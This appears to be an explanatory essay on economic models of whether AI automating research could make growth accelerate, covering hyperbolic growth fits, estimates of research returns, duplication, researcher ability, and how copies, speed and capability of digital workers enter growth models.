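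The value of r is just as uncertain. Kremer combined his historical result with modern growth, assuming that technology improves by 2 percent a year while population grows by 1 percent. This gives a φ of 0.4 and a λ of 1.2, so r is 2, compared with about 0.32 in the estimates that Erdil and Besiroglu use. Much of the gap arises because Kremer divided technology growth by population growth, whereas Bloom and colleagues divided it by the much faster growth of research effort. Automating research alone is enough for hyperbolic growth if r is 2, but not if it is 0.32.

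The relationship between population and its growth rate also broke down. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to 2,000 years of population estimates and calculated, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman noted in a 2020 post for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that published Davidson's report, that world population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968, eight years after the curve was published, and had since fallen by half.

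The reason was that people stopped having more children as they grew richer. Von Foerster's equation could not represent this change because it had no variable for income. Kremer's fuller model includes the change: technology eventually improves faster than people can reproduce, incomes rise and birth rates fall. Kremer wrote in 1993, when the slowdown had already begun, so he was explaining it rather than predicting it. But family size in the richest countries had been falling since the late nineteenth century, and a forecaster in 1960 who looked at the cause of population growth could have anticipated the problem.

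### World output against a hyperbolic curve

Kremer studied population because he had no comparable series for output. Roodman assembled one. For population he used mainly the estimates that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978, as Kremer had. For income per person he used the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison, with a subsistence income of $400 a year in 10,000 BC and earlier. Multiplying the two gives world output. He then fitted an equation of this form:

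growth rate of Y = k Y^B − δ + random shocks

Here Y is world output, k is a constant and δ is the rate at which the economy's productive capacity decays. The exponent B measures how growth depends on the size of the economy. Growth is exponential if B is 0, but if B is positive, a larger economy grows faster and output can reach infinity at a finite date. The shocks represent events such as an epidemic that delays an invention by centuries. They also allow for the possibility that output never explodes.

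Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, which means that an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. In half of his simulated futures, output becomes infinite by 2047, and the chance that it never does is about one in 10^69. Most historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the distribution the equation predicts from the previous observation.

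Roodman did not take the date literally, and the random shocks in the equation do not cover the possibility that the equation itself is wrong. His checks gave reason to think it is. Output grew faster than the equation predicts during the Industrial Revolution, and since 1960 it has fallen increasingly far below the equation's predictions. The pattern is even clearer when he predicts each observation using only earlier data.

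Recent growth has been slower than the model implies. If B is 0.55, decay is negligible and there are no shocks, the growth rate equals 1 divided by the product of 0.55 and the number of years left before output becomes infinite. An economy due to explode in 2047 should therefore have been growing by 6.5 percent a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7 percent a year. The predicted explosion has also moved later. When Roodman stopped the data in 2000, the median date was 2031, so 19 more years of data delayed it by 16 years.

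The ancient data are also uncertain. Roodman uses published error ranges of 100 percent either way for 10,000 BC, 75 percent for the year 1 and 25 percent for 1700. Using several sources helps less than one would hope, because they borrow from one another. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for a book about the long-term future, finds that Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for his population estimates before 1500. Where Roodman lacked income figures for years before 1500, he assumed income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows average income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death.

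These errors may matter less than they appear to. Roodman raised and then lowered all the figures according to their error ranges, changing the ancient ones by a factor of 2.7, and the median explosion date stayed between 2043 and 2050. Kremer argues that random errors should hide the relationship he found rather than create it. If historians underestimate the population in one period, growth up to the next period looks too fast, so a small population appears to go with rapid growth. Neither argument covers errors in the timing of the rise. The data also fit other curves. Roodman mentions the economist Robin Hanson's model of history as a series of exponential growth modes, each faster than the last. It suggests that in the next mode, output will double within days.

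The long record of world output supports acceleration in the distant past but is a very poor guide to dates. Roodman's simulations also raise a doubt about direction, which Clancy was willing to concede. In one simulation output exploded, but when Roodman added an equation in which production uses up natural resources, the same economy collapsed to zero. He considers the collapse unrealistic, partly because people in the model keep investing as before while their resources disappear. Still, adding one omitted process reversed the result, so "faster growth, all else equal" is a safe conclusion only if all else stays roughly equal.

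### Two theories that fit the same century

Even the far better data from the twentieth century do not establish which theory of growth is right. Trammell's *Endogenous Growth and Excess Variety*, which he summarises in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, compares the two main explanations for why growth stayed steady while the number of researchers multiplied. One is the semi-endogenous explanation, that ideas get harder to find.

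In the rival theory, which Trammell calls second-wave endogenous growth, research is spread over more and more products. If the number of researchers and the number of products both rise fivefold, each product has as many researchers as before and improves at the same rate. People gain from the greater variety, but growth does not accelerate. *Growth Without Scale Effects* (Young, 1998) introduced this idea, arguing that when innovation becomes more profitable, firms may develop many different solutions to similar problems.

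Bloom and colleagues found that even on individual products, steady progress took ever more research, which seemed to settle the matter in favour of the semi-endogenous theory. But Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) have built a model that fits this finding without making growth depend on an ever-larger research workforce. In their model, new firms enter with new technologies, improve them until they run out of ideas, and then close. Other firms replace them with technologies that still have room for improvement. Research gets harder on every existing product, while the economy as a whole grows at a constant rate.

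Trammell thinks research productivity has fallen mostly, though probably not entirely, because ideas are getting harder to find. He also worries that people who study AI and growth have relied too heavily on the semi-endogenous theory. His own survey with Korinek uses almost no other theory for automated research, and Davidson mostly endorses it. He suggests that one reason for this reliance is that the theory's main proponent, Charles Jones, also happens to be interested in AI. This is a further reason not to assume that growth theorists in general share the view these works agree on.

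The choice of theory matters once machines do the research. In the semi-endogenous theory, enough automation makes growth hyperbolic. Trammell looked more closely at the models of the second-wave theory to see what it implies, and found a problem that, as far as he knew, nobody had noticed.

In these models, a constant number of researchers per product makes each product improve at a constant exponential rate. If society dropped some products and moved their researchers to the rest, the remaining products would improve faster. The models also assume that people will accept enough of the remaining products in place of the missing ones. Society could therefore produce infinite output in almost no time by shrinking the range of products quickly enough. Real researchers cannot change fields instantly, but even a slower version would bring enormous gains, and it is hard to believe that every country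 and large firm has missed the chance to try it.

Trammell sees two ways to keep the second-wave theory. The first is to assume, as Young did, that adding researchers to a single product soon yields very little improvement. In the extreme case, each product has a maximum rate of improvement, however many researchers work on it. This is plausible to a degree, since no team could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Full automation would then make growth rise without limit while output stayed finite, as in the other models where research has a maximum speed.

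The maximum speed then determines how soon growth becomes explosive. With technology improving by 1.3 percent a year, the AK economy that started at 5 percent growth took about 75 years to reach 30 percent. If technology can improve by 5 percent a year, the same economy takes only about 20.

The second way is to accept that the economy has been wasting most of its research on needless variety, because each entrepreneur needs a separate product to earn a profit. Trammell finds this much less plausible. If it were true, automated researchers could bring extremely fast growth just by coordinating on a narrow range of products, even if they were no cleverer or more numerous than the human researchers of several generations ago and could not build anything themselves.

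*The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) quantifies the supposed waste. Under standard assumptions in such models, permanently cutting the variety of goods to early modern levels would be worth as much to people as a one-off hundredfold increase in income. The paper concludes that the spread of research over more products is probably not the main reason growth has failed to accelerate. The second-wave theory could escape this objection by assuming severely diminishing returns to research, but the paper finds that assumption empirically questionable. Digital researchers would speed up growth the least in that version of the theory.

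## Whether research parameters measured on humans hold for machines

Economists estimated λ and φ from the past century of research, nearly all of it done by people, and models of explosive growth use the same values for machines. Even if the semi-endogenous theory explains that century correctly, this works only if λ and φ are structural parameters. A structural parameter keeps its value when the system under study changes, in this case when digital workers replace human researchers.

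### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that many of the relations in economists' models were not structural, meaning that they could change when policy changed. In the standard example, older data showed that unemployment was usually low when inflation was high, so a government might have hoped to create jobs by letting prices rise faster. But the pattern held only because prices rose unexpectedly, so firms earned more on each sale and hired more workers before wages caught up. If a government keeps inflation high on purpose, workers expect it and ask for higher wages in advance, so firms have no reason to hire more and the pattern disappears.

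People base their decisions on the conditions they expect, so a relation estimated under one set of conditions can change under another. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

The critique applies to λ because λ depends partly on what firms decide to work on. If ten firms race for the same patent, nine of them waste most of their effort. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models how AI could change such decisions. Firms in the model can combine similar ideas, which usually works but brings small improvements, or very different ideas, which is riskier but brings large ones. AI makes the risky combinations easier, but it also helps competitors replace each invention sooner, which leaves less time to profit from it. Under some conditions, firms become more ambitious as more of the research is automated, up to a threshold, and less ambitious beyond it. This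 result is theoretical, but it shows why firms with digital researchers might choose projects differently than they do now.

Lucas was concerned with the same people making different choices, but digital workers would also change who does the research. Estimates of λ and φ from human research mix facts about the world with facts about people. For example, nobody can discover the structure of DNA a second time, but it is human researchers who need decades of education and can exchange ideas only by talking and writing.

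Applying those estimates to machines means assuming that λ and φ are the same for research by machines as for research by humans. This is a natural default because there is no long record of research by machines, but there are reasons to expect the values for machines to differ, some suggesting higher values and others lower.

### Measuring research productivity

The most widely used estimates come from Bloom and colleagues (*American Economic Review*, 2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. They measure technology growth as average TFP growth in each decade since the 1930s. To count researchers, they divide spending on intellectual property (including software, books, music and films) by the earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of such men the money could have hired.

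By this measure, American research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, or about 5 percent a year. David Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation* quotes Bloom and colleagues as writing that it "falls in half every 13 years". The 23-fold rise in the number of researchers accounts for most of the decline, and slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than two.

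Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in particular technologies. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85 percent of the firms they studied.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" finds that research productivity is falling, but the result depends partly on how the paper defines an idea. It counts a new idea as a fixed percentage improvement in technology, so a researcher who adds the same absolute amount every year becomes less productive by this measure. The paper accepts that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

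Dividing the growth rate of technology by R shows where a decline can come from:

g_A / R = c R^(λ−1) / A^(1−φ)

Research productivity falls as researchers multiply if λ is below 1, and as technology improves if φ is below 1. Bloom and colleagues' calculation sets λ to 1, which attributes the whole decline to φ. For the US economy, this gives a φ of −2.1 (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024, *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*). The returns to research, r, are then 1/3.1, or 0.32.

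### The same past with different exponents

If the number of researchers and the level of technology both grow at steady rates, only the ratio r = λ/(1−φ) can be estimated from the data. Trammell and Korinek point out that Bloom and colleagues' estimates therefore cannot show whether λ and 1−φ are both low or both high.

Two different pairs of values for λ and 1−φ fit steady growth equally well, and both give an r of 0.32. With λ at 1 and 1−φ at 3.1, researchers never duplicate one another's work, but each discovery makes the next one much harder. With λ at 0.4 and 1−φ at 1.25, they duplicate a lot, but ideas get harder to find more slowly. In the second case, a 23-fold rise in the number of researchers lowers research productivity about 6.6-fold through duplication, and better technology lowers it another 3.5-fold. Productivity therefore falls about 23-fold in total, which offsets the rise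 in researchers and keeps growth steady.

Suppose the number of researchers suddenly rises a hundredfold and then keeps growing by 4 percent a year. Without duplication, technology at first improves 100 times as fast as before. With heavy duplication, it improves only about 6 times as fast, because 100^0.4 is 6.3. In both cases, the burst fades as the easier discoveries run out, and technology ends up about 4.4 times as high as it would otherwise have been, because 100^0.32 is 4.4.

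| After a hundredfold rise in researchers | No duplication (λ = 1, 1−φ = 3.1) | Heavy duplication (λ = 0.4, 1−φ = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pace of progress, compared with before | 100 times | 6.3 times |
| Technology after 1 year, compared with its old path | 1.67 times | 1.07 times |
| After 10 years | 3.1 times | 1.6 times |
| After 50 years | 4.2 times | 3.0 times |
| Eventually | 4.4 times | 4.4 times |

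Technology reaches twice the level of its old path in 2 years without duplication and in 19 years with heavy duplication. A forecaster who knew r exactly but not the extent of duplication could be wrong by more than a decade about when the benefits would arrive.

The split between λ and φ also matters if digital researchers arrive gradually. If the research workforce starts at its present size and doubles every ten months, as computing capacity has, technology growth without duplication climbs from 1.3 percent a year towards 30 percent, passing 15 percent in the fourth year. With heavy duplication, growth has the same starting point and limit but doesn't pass 15 percent until the tenth year.

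Growth accelerates if r + d > 1, so λ and φ affect whether it accelerates only through r. For a given r, their values still affect how soon it accelerates. With r at 0.32, output in the fully automated economy that starts at 5 percent growth becomes infinite after 82 years if λ is 1 and after about 112 years if λ is 0.4.

If λ and 1−φ are both close to zero, technology improves at nearly the same rate however many researchers there are. This is roughly the version of the second-wave theory in which research has a maximum speed. That version is also consistent with steady growth, so the American record as a whole cannot rule it out.

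### Whether researchers have become less able

Some of the decline in research productivity may come from a fall in the average ability of researchers. By Ekerdt and Wu's count, the share of American workers in research rose from 0.6 percent in 1960 to 1.4 percent in 2017. If the most able people were already researchers in 1960, those who joined later were less able on average.

Nobody can observe research ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. Researchers' earnings have become more unequal since 1960, as one would expect if the profession now includes people of more varied ability. Researchers who leave for other work also earn less than those who stay. If the people who leave are the ones who almost chose other work to begin with, newcomers who almost chose other work are probably below average too.

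Ekerdt and Wu fit a model to these facts and estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. They attribute the fall mainly to the expansion of college education. Their 2026 supplement to *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* updates the figure to 52.6 percent for 1960 to 2021.

Bloom and colleagues' adjustment for wages does not remove this effect. If average ability and average pay both halve, the same research budget hires twice as many people. Their method then counts twice as many researchers, although total ability has not changed.

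Falling average ability and duplication both make extra researchers less productive. Average ability falls only while research takes a growing share of the population, whereas duplication gets worse whenever the number of researchers grows, even if their share is constant. Ekerdt and Wu therefore treat the fall in ability as temporary. Once they allow for it, semi-endogenous models predict long-run growth 1.85 times as high, equivalent to multiplying r by 1.85.

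The choice of data affects r about as much as the correction does. Trammell and Korinek put the corrected value at about 0.6, which is close to a starting value of 0.32 multiplied by the correction of 1.85. But Ekerdt and Wu's own head count since 1960 gives a φ of −0.8 before any correction. With λ at 1, r is then 0.56, and the correction raises it to about 1. At that value, automating research alone would bring the economy to the threshold of hyperbolic growth, even if people still did all the production.

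The higher r applies to digital workers if a company can run a million copies of its best AI researcher, because every copy is as able as the original, while exceptional human researchers are scarce. This is the best-supported reason to expect higher returns from machines, since it relies on data about people and on the fact that digital workers can, by definition, be copied.

The data on researchers' ability are still indirect. Patent records are consistent with later researchers being less able on average. Inventors who began patenting in the 2010s received about 43 percent fewer citations than those who began in the 1980s, after adjustment for the year of the patent. But Ekerdt and Wu warn that later inventors may be learning more slowly from experience because they have more existing knowledge to master. In that case, harder research would explain part of the gap in citations.

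### Learning, search and duplication

As knowledge accumulates, human researchers have more to learn, and each has to learn it separately. Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economist Ben Jones, who found that inventors now get their first patent at a later age and work in larger teams. A company could train one digital worker in the same material and then copy that worker. If long training is an important reason ideas get harder to find, φ should be higher for machines.

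Trammell and Korinek describe another limit that machines might escape. Many inventions combine existing ideas, and a person can consider only a few ideas at a time. A field with 100 ideas contains 4,950 possible pairs but 161,700 possible groups of three, and the number rises steeply for larger groups. People may therefore run out of good pairs long before the good larger combinations are exhausted. A larger AI model that could consider many ideas at once would then find new ideas more easily than the record of human research suggests.

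Trammell and Korinek also give a reason why λ might be higher. A country can expand human research only by adding separate brains, which exchange information slowly, but a company could expand automated research by building one larger system instead of many small ones. They compare ignoring this possibility to estimating the benefits of a larger population while assuming that everyone must live on a separate farm, with no laboratories or cities.

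Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, expects AI to raise both exponents. He thinks AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, and choose better research directions, which would raise λ. He criticises growth models calibrated on more than 40 years of data, because most of those data predate the recent progress in AI. He accepts that the evidence for higher exponents is anecdotal so far.

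The effects in Coey's examples might not change the exponents. If AI makes every researcher twice as productive, it doubles the constant c in the idea production function. With 1−φ at 3.1, technology ends up 25 percent higher than it otherwise would, but its long-run growth rate doesn't change. AI raises φ only if its advantage increases as knowledge accumulates. That is plausible for searching the scientific literature, which is more useful when there is more literature to search. AI raises λ only if it reduces the waste from having many researchers at work, for example by telling each of them what the others have tried. Anecdotes about productive scientists don't distinguish these effects from a higher c.

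Copying could also make duplication worse. Human researchers differ in education and taste, so they tend to try different things. A thousand copies of one AI model are more likely to have the same first idea. Bazzichi and colleagues review early evidence on scientists who use AI. In one study, Hao and colleagues found that these scientists published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6 percent. In another, Hill and Stein found that the AI system AlphaFold2 led biologists to do more research on proteins whose structure had been unknown, so AI does not always push researchers towards familiar subjects.

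These studies are weak evidence about digital workers. Scientists who adopt AI may have been more productive already, and a 4.6 percent narrowing is small compared with a tripling of papers. A company that owned all the copies could also assign each one a different problem, which nobody can do with the world's scientists.

Other obstacles do not depend on who does the research. Some discoveries come from watching how products work in use, so a growing number of researchers might have to wait for the rest of the economy to supply new information. Trammell and Korinek suggest that this could eventually hold back even a large population of "virtual Einsteins". λ would then fall as the number of researchers grew, and a single value estimated from the past would be too optimistic. American data cannot rule this out, because research effort rose 23-fold over about eight decades and never a hundredfold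 within a few years. The easiest discoveries also run out no matter who makes them, and faster research uses them up sooner.

Nobody has measured r for machines over a long period, so the size of the error is unknown. In an economy where machines do all the work, initial growth is 5 percent and λ is 1, output becomes infinite after 82 years if r is 0.32. Halving r extends this to 145 years, and doubling it shortens it to 51. Growth accelerates in all three cases, so a moderate error in r mainly affects when output becomes infinite, rather than whether growth accelerates.

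### How to test the exponents

Sudden changes in the number of researchers could let economists estimate λ and φ separately, because the immediate effect on progress depends on λ, while how that effect fades as technology improves depends on φ. Such changes are rare among humans. Ekerdt and Wu cite one attempt, by the economist Michael Peters, who studied the expulsions that abruptly moved large numbers of people in Germany after the Second World War. He estimated φ at 0.88, far from −2.1. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since a region can draw in ideas from elsewhere more easily than the whole world can, but the gap shows that evidence from steady growth has done little to settle the value of φ.

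Sudden changes are much easier to arrange with digital workers. A laboratory could choose a problem with a measurable result, such as making a program run faster, and give it to 100 copies of an AI model for a short period. It could then give 1,000 copies the same starting point and the same amount of time. If the larger group makes ten times as much progress, λ is 1, and if it makes only 2.5 times as much, λ is 0.4.

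The laboratory could estimate φ by keeping the number of copies constant for longer and measuring how the growth rate falls. The growth rate halves each time the program's speed rises by 25 percent if 1−φ is 3.1, or by 74 percent if 1−φ is 1.25. Comparing these results with those of human teams working on the same problem would show whether the exponents differ between people and machines.

The laboratory would have to use the same AI model throughout. If it switched to a better one halfway, the average ability of its researchers would rise, and φ would look higher than it is. Ekerdt and Wu found the opposite error in the human data, where a fall in researchers' average ability made φ look too low. The experiment would also have to cover many problems, because one program may be close to its maximum speed while technology as a whole could still improve a great deal.

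Outside a laboratory, economists could compare fields in which machines do most of the research with fields in which people do. They would need to check whether research productivity falls more slowly in the automated fields as technology improves, since a higher c also produces fast progress at first. They would also need a new way to count research effort, because Bloom and colleagues divided spending by wages. Digital workers earn no wages, and one copy may do in an hour what another does in a day.

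## How copying and speed fit into a count of workers

The models described so far measure labour by counting workers, but a company can get more work out of its digital workers in four ways. It can run more copies, run each copy faster, pay less for each copy, or switch to an AI model that can do things no earlier model, and perhaps no person, could do. Most growth models record all four as an increase in a single number. This simplification is reasonable for extra copies and lower prices, but it can give badly wrong answers for speed and ability.

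### Adding machines to people

The economist Robin Hanson put machine workers into a growth model as early as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). In a later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, labour is simply

L = H + U

where H is the number of human workers and U is the number of machines that can replace them. While computers are expensive, nobody buys machine workers and U is zero. Once a machine can earn as much doing a person's job as it could as an ordinary computer, investors buy as many as the economy can use.

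Long-run growth in Hanson's model is

(g_A + a g_H + b p) / (1 − k − b)

Here g_A is the growth rate of general technology, g_H is the growth rate of the human population, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. The numbers a, b and k measure how strongly output responds to human labour, computers and other capital. Before machines replace people, Hanson sets a at 0.25, b at 0.02 and k at 0.5. Once computers take over labour's part, a falls to zero and b rises to 0.27. With technology improving by 1 percent a year, population growing by 1.5 percent and computer prices halving every two years, growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent.

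Nearly all of that jump comes from falling prices. If computer prices stayed constant, the same equation would give growth of 2.9 percent without machine workers and 4.3 percent with them. Falling prices also lower wages, because a person can't earn more than it costs to use a machine that does the same work. In this model, wages eventually halve every two years too, although people who own a share of the machines can still get richer.

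Hanson's results are more fragile when technology improves through production experience instead of at a fixed rate. He chooses parameters that reproduce ordinary growth, then lets machines take over a little of the work by lowering a from 0.25 to 0.24. This small change turns steady growth into endless acceleration. That sensitivity is a reason to distrust this version, and Hanson relies on the more cautious fixed-rate version.

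He also considers the case where people's advantage over computers varies from job to job. Computers take the jobs where that advantage is smallest and move on to harder ones as they get cheaper. If jobs are ranked by people's advantage, and the advantage triples between the job a quarter of the way up and the job three quarters of the way up, computers could go from doing 25 percent of jobs to 75 percent in about four years when output per person is growing by 22 percent a year. But a computer that is three times worse at a job only has to be three times cheaper to compete, so differences in ability still amount to differences in price.

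### Copies and the chips that run them

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use what has become the usual formula for digital labour. With m for the computing power that one copy needs, it is

L = H + A K / m

K is the computing power available for running AI models, and A is the efficiency of AI software, set to 1 at the start. A company with enough chips for 1,000 digital researchers can have 2,000 by doubling its chips or by making its software twice as efficient. If chips halve in price, the same budget buys twice as much K. The formula therefore handles more copies and cheaper copies well. It also accounts for better software enlarging the workforce without new hardware, which has no human counterpart.

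A count of workers leaves out the cost of training, which a company pays only once because the trained skill is nonrival. If training costs $1 billion, it adds $1 million to the cost of each worker when the company runs 1,000 copies, but only $1,000 when it runs a million.

Dominic Coey suggests giving digital labour its own stock, D, alongside machines and people. For a single task, his equations are

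Y = a_K K + a_L L + a_D D

dD/dt = I − δ D

Y is now the output of that task, and each a is the productivity of one input in it. For the economy as a whole, I is investment in digital labour and δ is the share of the stock of digital labour that wears out each year. If companies install enough chips for 300,000 digital workers a year and 30 percent of the stock wears out annually, D levels off at one million.

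Coey's equations separate D from the productivity a_D. D grows slowly because someone has to build the chips, but a_D can jump overnight for every copy when a company replaces its AI model with a better one. Productivity can also be high in programming and zero in plumbing, so a digital worker needn't be equivalent to a whole person. Coey offers this as a possible extension and says that suggesting one is vastly easier than building a model with it. The equation still adds the inputs together, so enough copies can replace any person wherever a_D is even slightly above zero.

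### Fifty researchers or one who thinks fifty times faster

Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power to run either 50 copies at human speed or one copy at 50 times human speed. The usual formula gives 50 digital researchers in both cases. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, measure research input in a similar way, so 200 people working for a year count twice as much as 100 people.

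A project might take one researcher 100 days, with 80 spent thinking and 20 spent waiting for experiments. If the researcher thinks 50 times faster, the thinking takes 1.6 days but the waiting still takes 20. The project then takes 21.6 days, which is about 4.6 times as fast. Fifty researchers working in parallel would be about 7 times as fast as one if the parallelisation exponent λ is 0.5, because the square root of 50 is 7.1.

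In this example, extra workers help more than extra speed, but a small change reverses the result. With only 10 days of waiting, the fast researcher would finish about 8.5 times sooner. The two options are equal when waiting takes about 12 percent of the original time. Speed also has a limit, since a project with 20 days of waiting takes at least 20 days, however fast the researcher thinks.

λ does not describe the benefit of speed, because it reflects duplication among people who work at the same time. A single fast researcher finishes one step before starting the next, and so avoids this waste. The same is true of a group. If all its members and all their experiments ran twice as fast, a year's progress would take six months, whatever the value of λ. Speed therefore belongs outside the exponent in the idea production function:

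dA/dt = c S R^λ A^φ

S = 1 / (w + (1−w)/s)

Here s is the speed of thought compared with a person's, w is the share of the original time spent waiting, and S is the resulting speed-up.

Treating fast copies as extra researchers gives speed the exponent λ, which can be a large error. In the heavy-duplication case from the American estimates, λ is 0.4 and 1−φ is 1.25. With these values, having fifty times as many researchers eventually makes technology 3.5 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. Having researchers work fifty times as fast, with no waiting, makes it 23 times as advanced. With 20 percent waiting, the figure falls to 3.4.

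Nobody knows how much of AI research is unavoidable waiting. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, suggest imagining a company with the same computing power as a normal AI company but a fifth as many staff, each working at one-fiftieth of the speed. Anyone who expects that company to make much less progress should also expect a company with far faster and more numerous staff to make much more. The comparison is useful, but the effects may not be symmetrical, because the slow company might run out of good ideas for experiments, while the fast one might have more ideas than it has computing power to test.

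### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI companies need computing power to run both experiments and digital researchers. Whitfill and Wu use an elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily research labour can replace the computing power used in experiments. They ask whether AI software could improve at an accelerating rate with a fixed amount of hardware.

| How easily labour replaces experimental computing power | Condition for acceleration with fixed hardware |
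|---|---|
| Easily (σ above 1) | φ + λ > 1 |
| Moderately (σ exactly 1) | φ + bλ > 1, where b is labour's weight in research |
| With difficulty (σ below 1) | φ > 1 |

The condition in the top row is the same as r > 1, with r measured for AI software alone. The condition in the bottom row is far harder to meet, because a φ above 1 would mean that even a fixed number of human researchers made progress at an accelerating rate, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

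*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes the middle case for research as a whole, setting b at 0.7 because wages make up about 70 percent of research and development spending. A hundredfold increase in cognitive labour, with the same equipment and physical labour, then raises research effort only 25-fold, before any loss to duplication. But wages also pay for physical work, so 0.7 may be too high for digital workers without bodies.

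To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. The more a company increases computing power per researcher in response, the more easily one must be able to replace the other, and the higher σ is. Their estimate was 2.58, which would mean that experiments need not hold back digital researchers.

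But the largest AI models were also growing, and some experiments are useful only at nearly full size. When Whitfill and Wu assumed that research depends on the number of such experiments, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all. The results differ so much because the price of a given amount of computation fell, while the price of an experiment on a model as large as the latest ones rose faster than wages.

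A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* gives a reason to take the pessimistic version seriously. He doubts that researchers could have invented reasoning models, or taught AI models to use tools, however many experiments they ran on a model as small as GPT-2. Such a model may be too weak for the methods to show any effect.

Neither estimate is reliable. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power differently, the 2.58 falls to 0.89. That is below 1, where the much harder condition for acceleration applies, although they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. The other estimate has a deeper problem, because they had almost no data on research computing power and set it at one third of training computing power for every company and year. The number of full-size experiments a company could run therefore never changes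 in their data, and the estimate depends entirely on how staff numbers moved with prices.

Later evidence makes the one-third assumption look doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing power for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. The paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It proposes asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but about the right quantities.

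### How many weak researchers equal a strong one

A better AI model can enter a count of workers only through an exchange rate between ability and numbers. Davidson and colleagues count any improvement in ability that helps research as much as a doubling of efficiency as one doubling of software. Cunningham and colleagues use an explicit formula, in which the effective number of digital researchers is

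N = K C^γ

K is again the computing power that runs them. C is their ability, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. Older research on the tradeoff between better models and more computation implies that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, so each extra point on the index is equivalent to having 16 to 35 percent more copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so one copy of the newer model would be worth between 11 and 120 copies of the older one.

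The range is wide, but Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to the whole idea of an exchange rate. If numbers could always make up for ability, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that conclusion implausible, which seems right.

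Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer one way to avoid the problem. They compare possible improvements to a piece of software to apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly but can reach only the low apples, while a person picks slowly and can reach all of them. If q is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is

q e^(−hH − aM) + (1−q) e^(−hH)

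H and M are the amounts spent on people and machines, and h and a are the rates at which each finds apples. M appears only in the term for low apples.

Suppose machines can reach 60 percent of the apples and, for the same money, find them ten times as fast as people. If h is 1 per million dollars, the best plan is to spend the first $260,000 on machines and everything after that on people. The machines pick 56 percent of the apples, which would cost about $810,000 with people alone. But spending another $260,000 on machines would add only 4 percent of the apples. So two digital workers can be worse than two people on a project even when one digital worker is as good as one person.

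This model predicts a jump in progress with each new generation of AI models, followed by a slowdown. Progress can sustain itself without people only if the robot grows taller as it picks. If each additional apple adds β to its height, and f is the density of apples at the height it has reached, the condition is

f β > 1

In other words, each time you grow a little taller, you must reach enough new apples to fuel more growth than the time before. Whether AI research meets this condition depends on how many fairly easy improvements remain. Some parts of the software have little room left to improve. Cunningham and colleagues point out that code already running at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed.

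METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested the idea on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It interviewed two leading contestants and estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,400, for each 1 percent improvement. It then had AI agents work on the problem and looked for the budget at which people would start to do better. That budget was up to about $3,000 for the best agents, while two older models made no real progress. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, so the digital labour cost little.

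The pattern fits the apple-picking model, but it comes from six runs on one problem, with a setup that METR considers inefficient. The Decoder notes that METR did not include several stronger AI models that companies had since released. Newer agents may reach higher, which the apple-picking model would also predict.

### Efficiency and capability

Cunningham and Shetty assume that digital workers are plentiful. Tadepalli models both how many there are and what they can do. In his model, AI research consists of many tasks, all necessary. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks. Physical computing power and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

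The table applies his formula to a laboratory with 100 human researchers and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. Each entry shows total research effort as the number of human researchers who could do the same work without AI.

| Tasks only people can do | Digital labour worth 1,000 researchers | Worth 10,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 960 | 2,200 | 2,500 |
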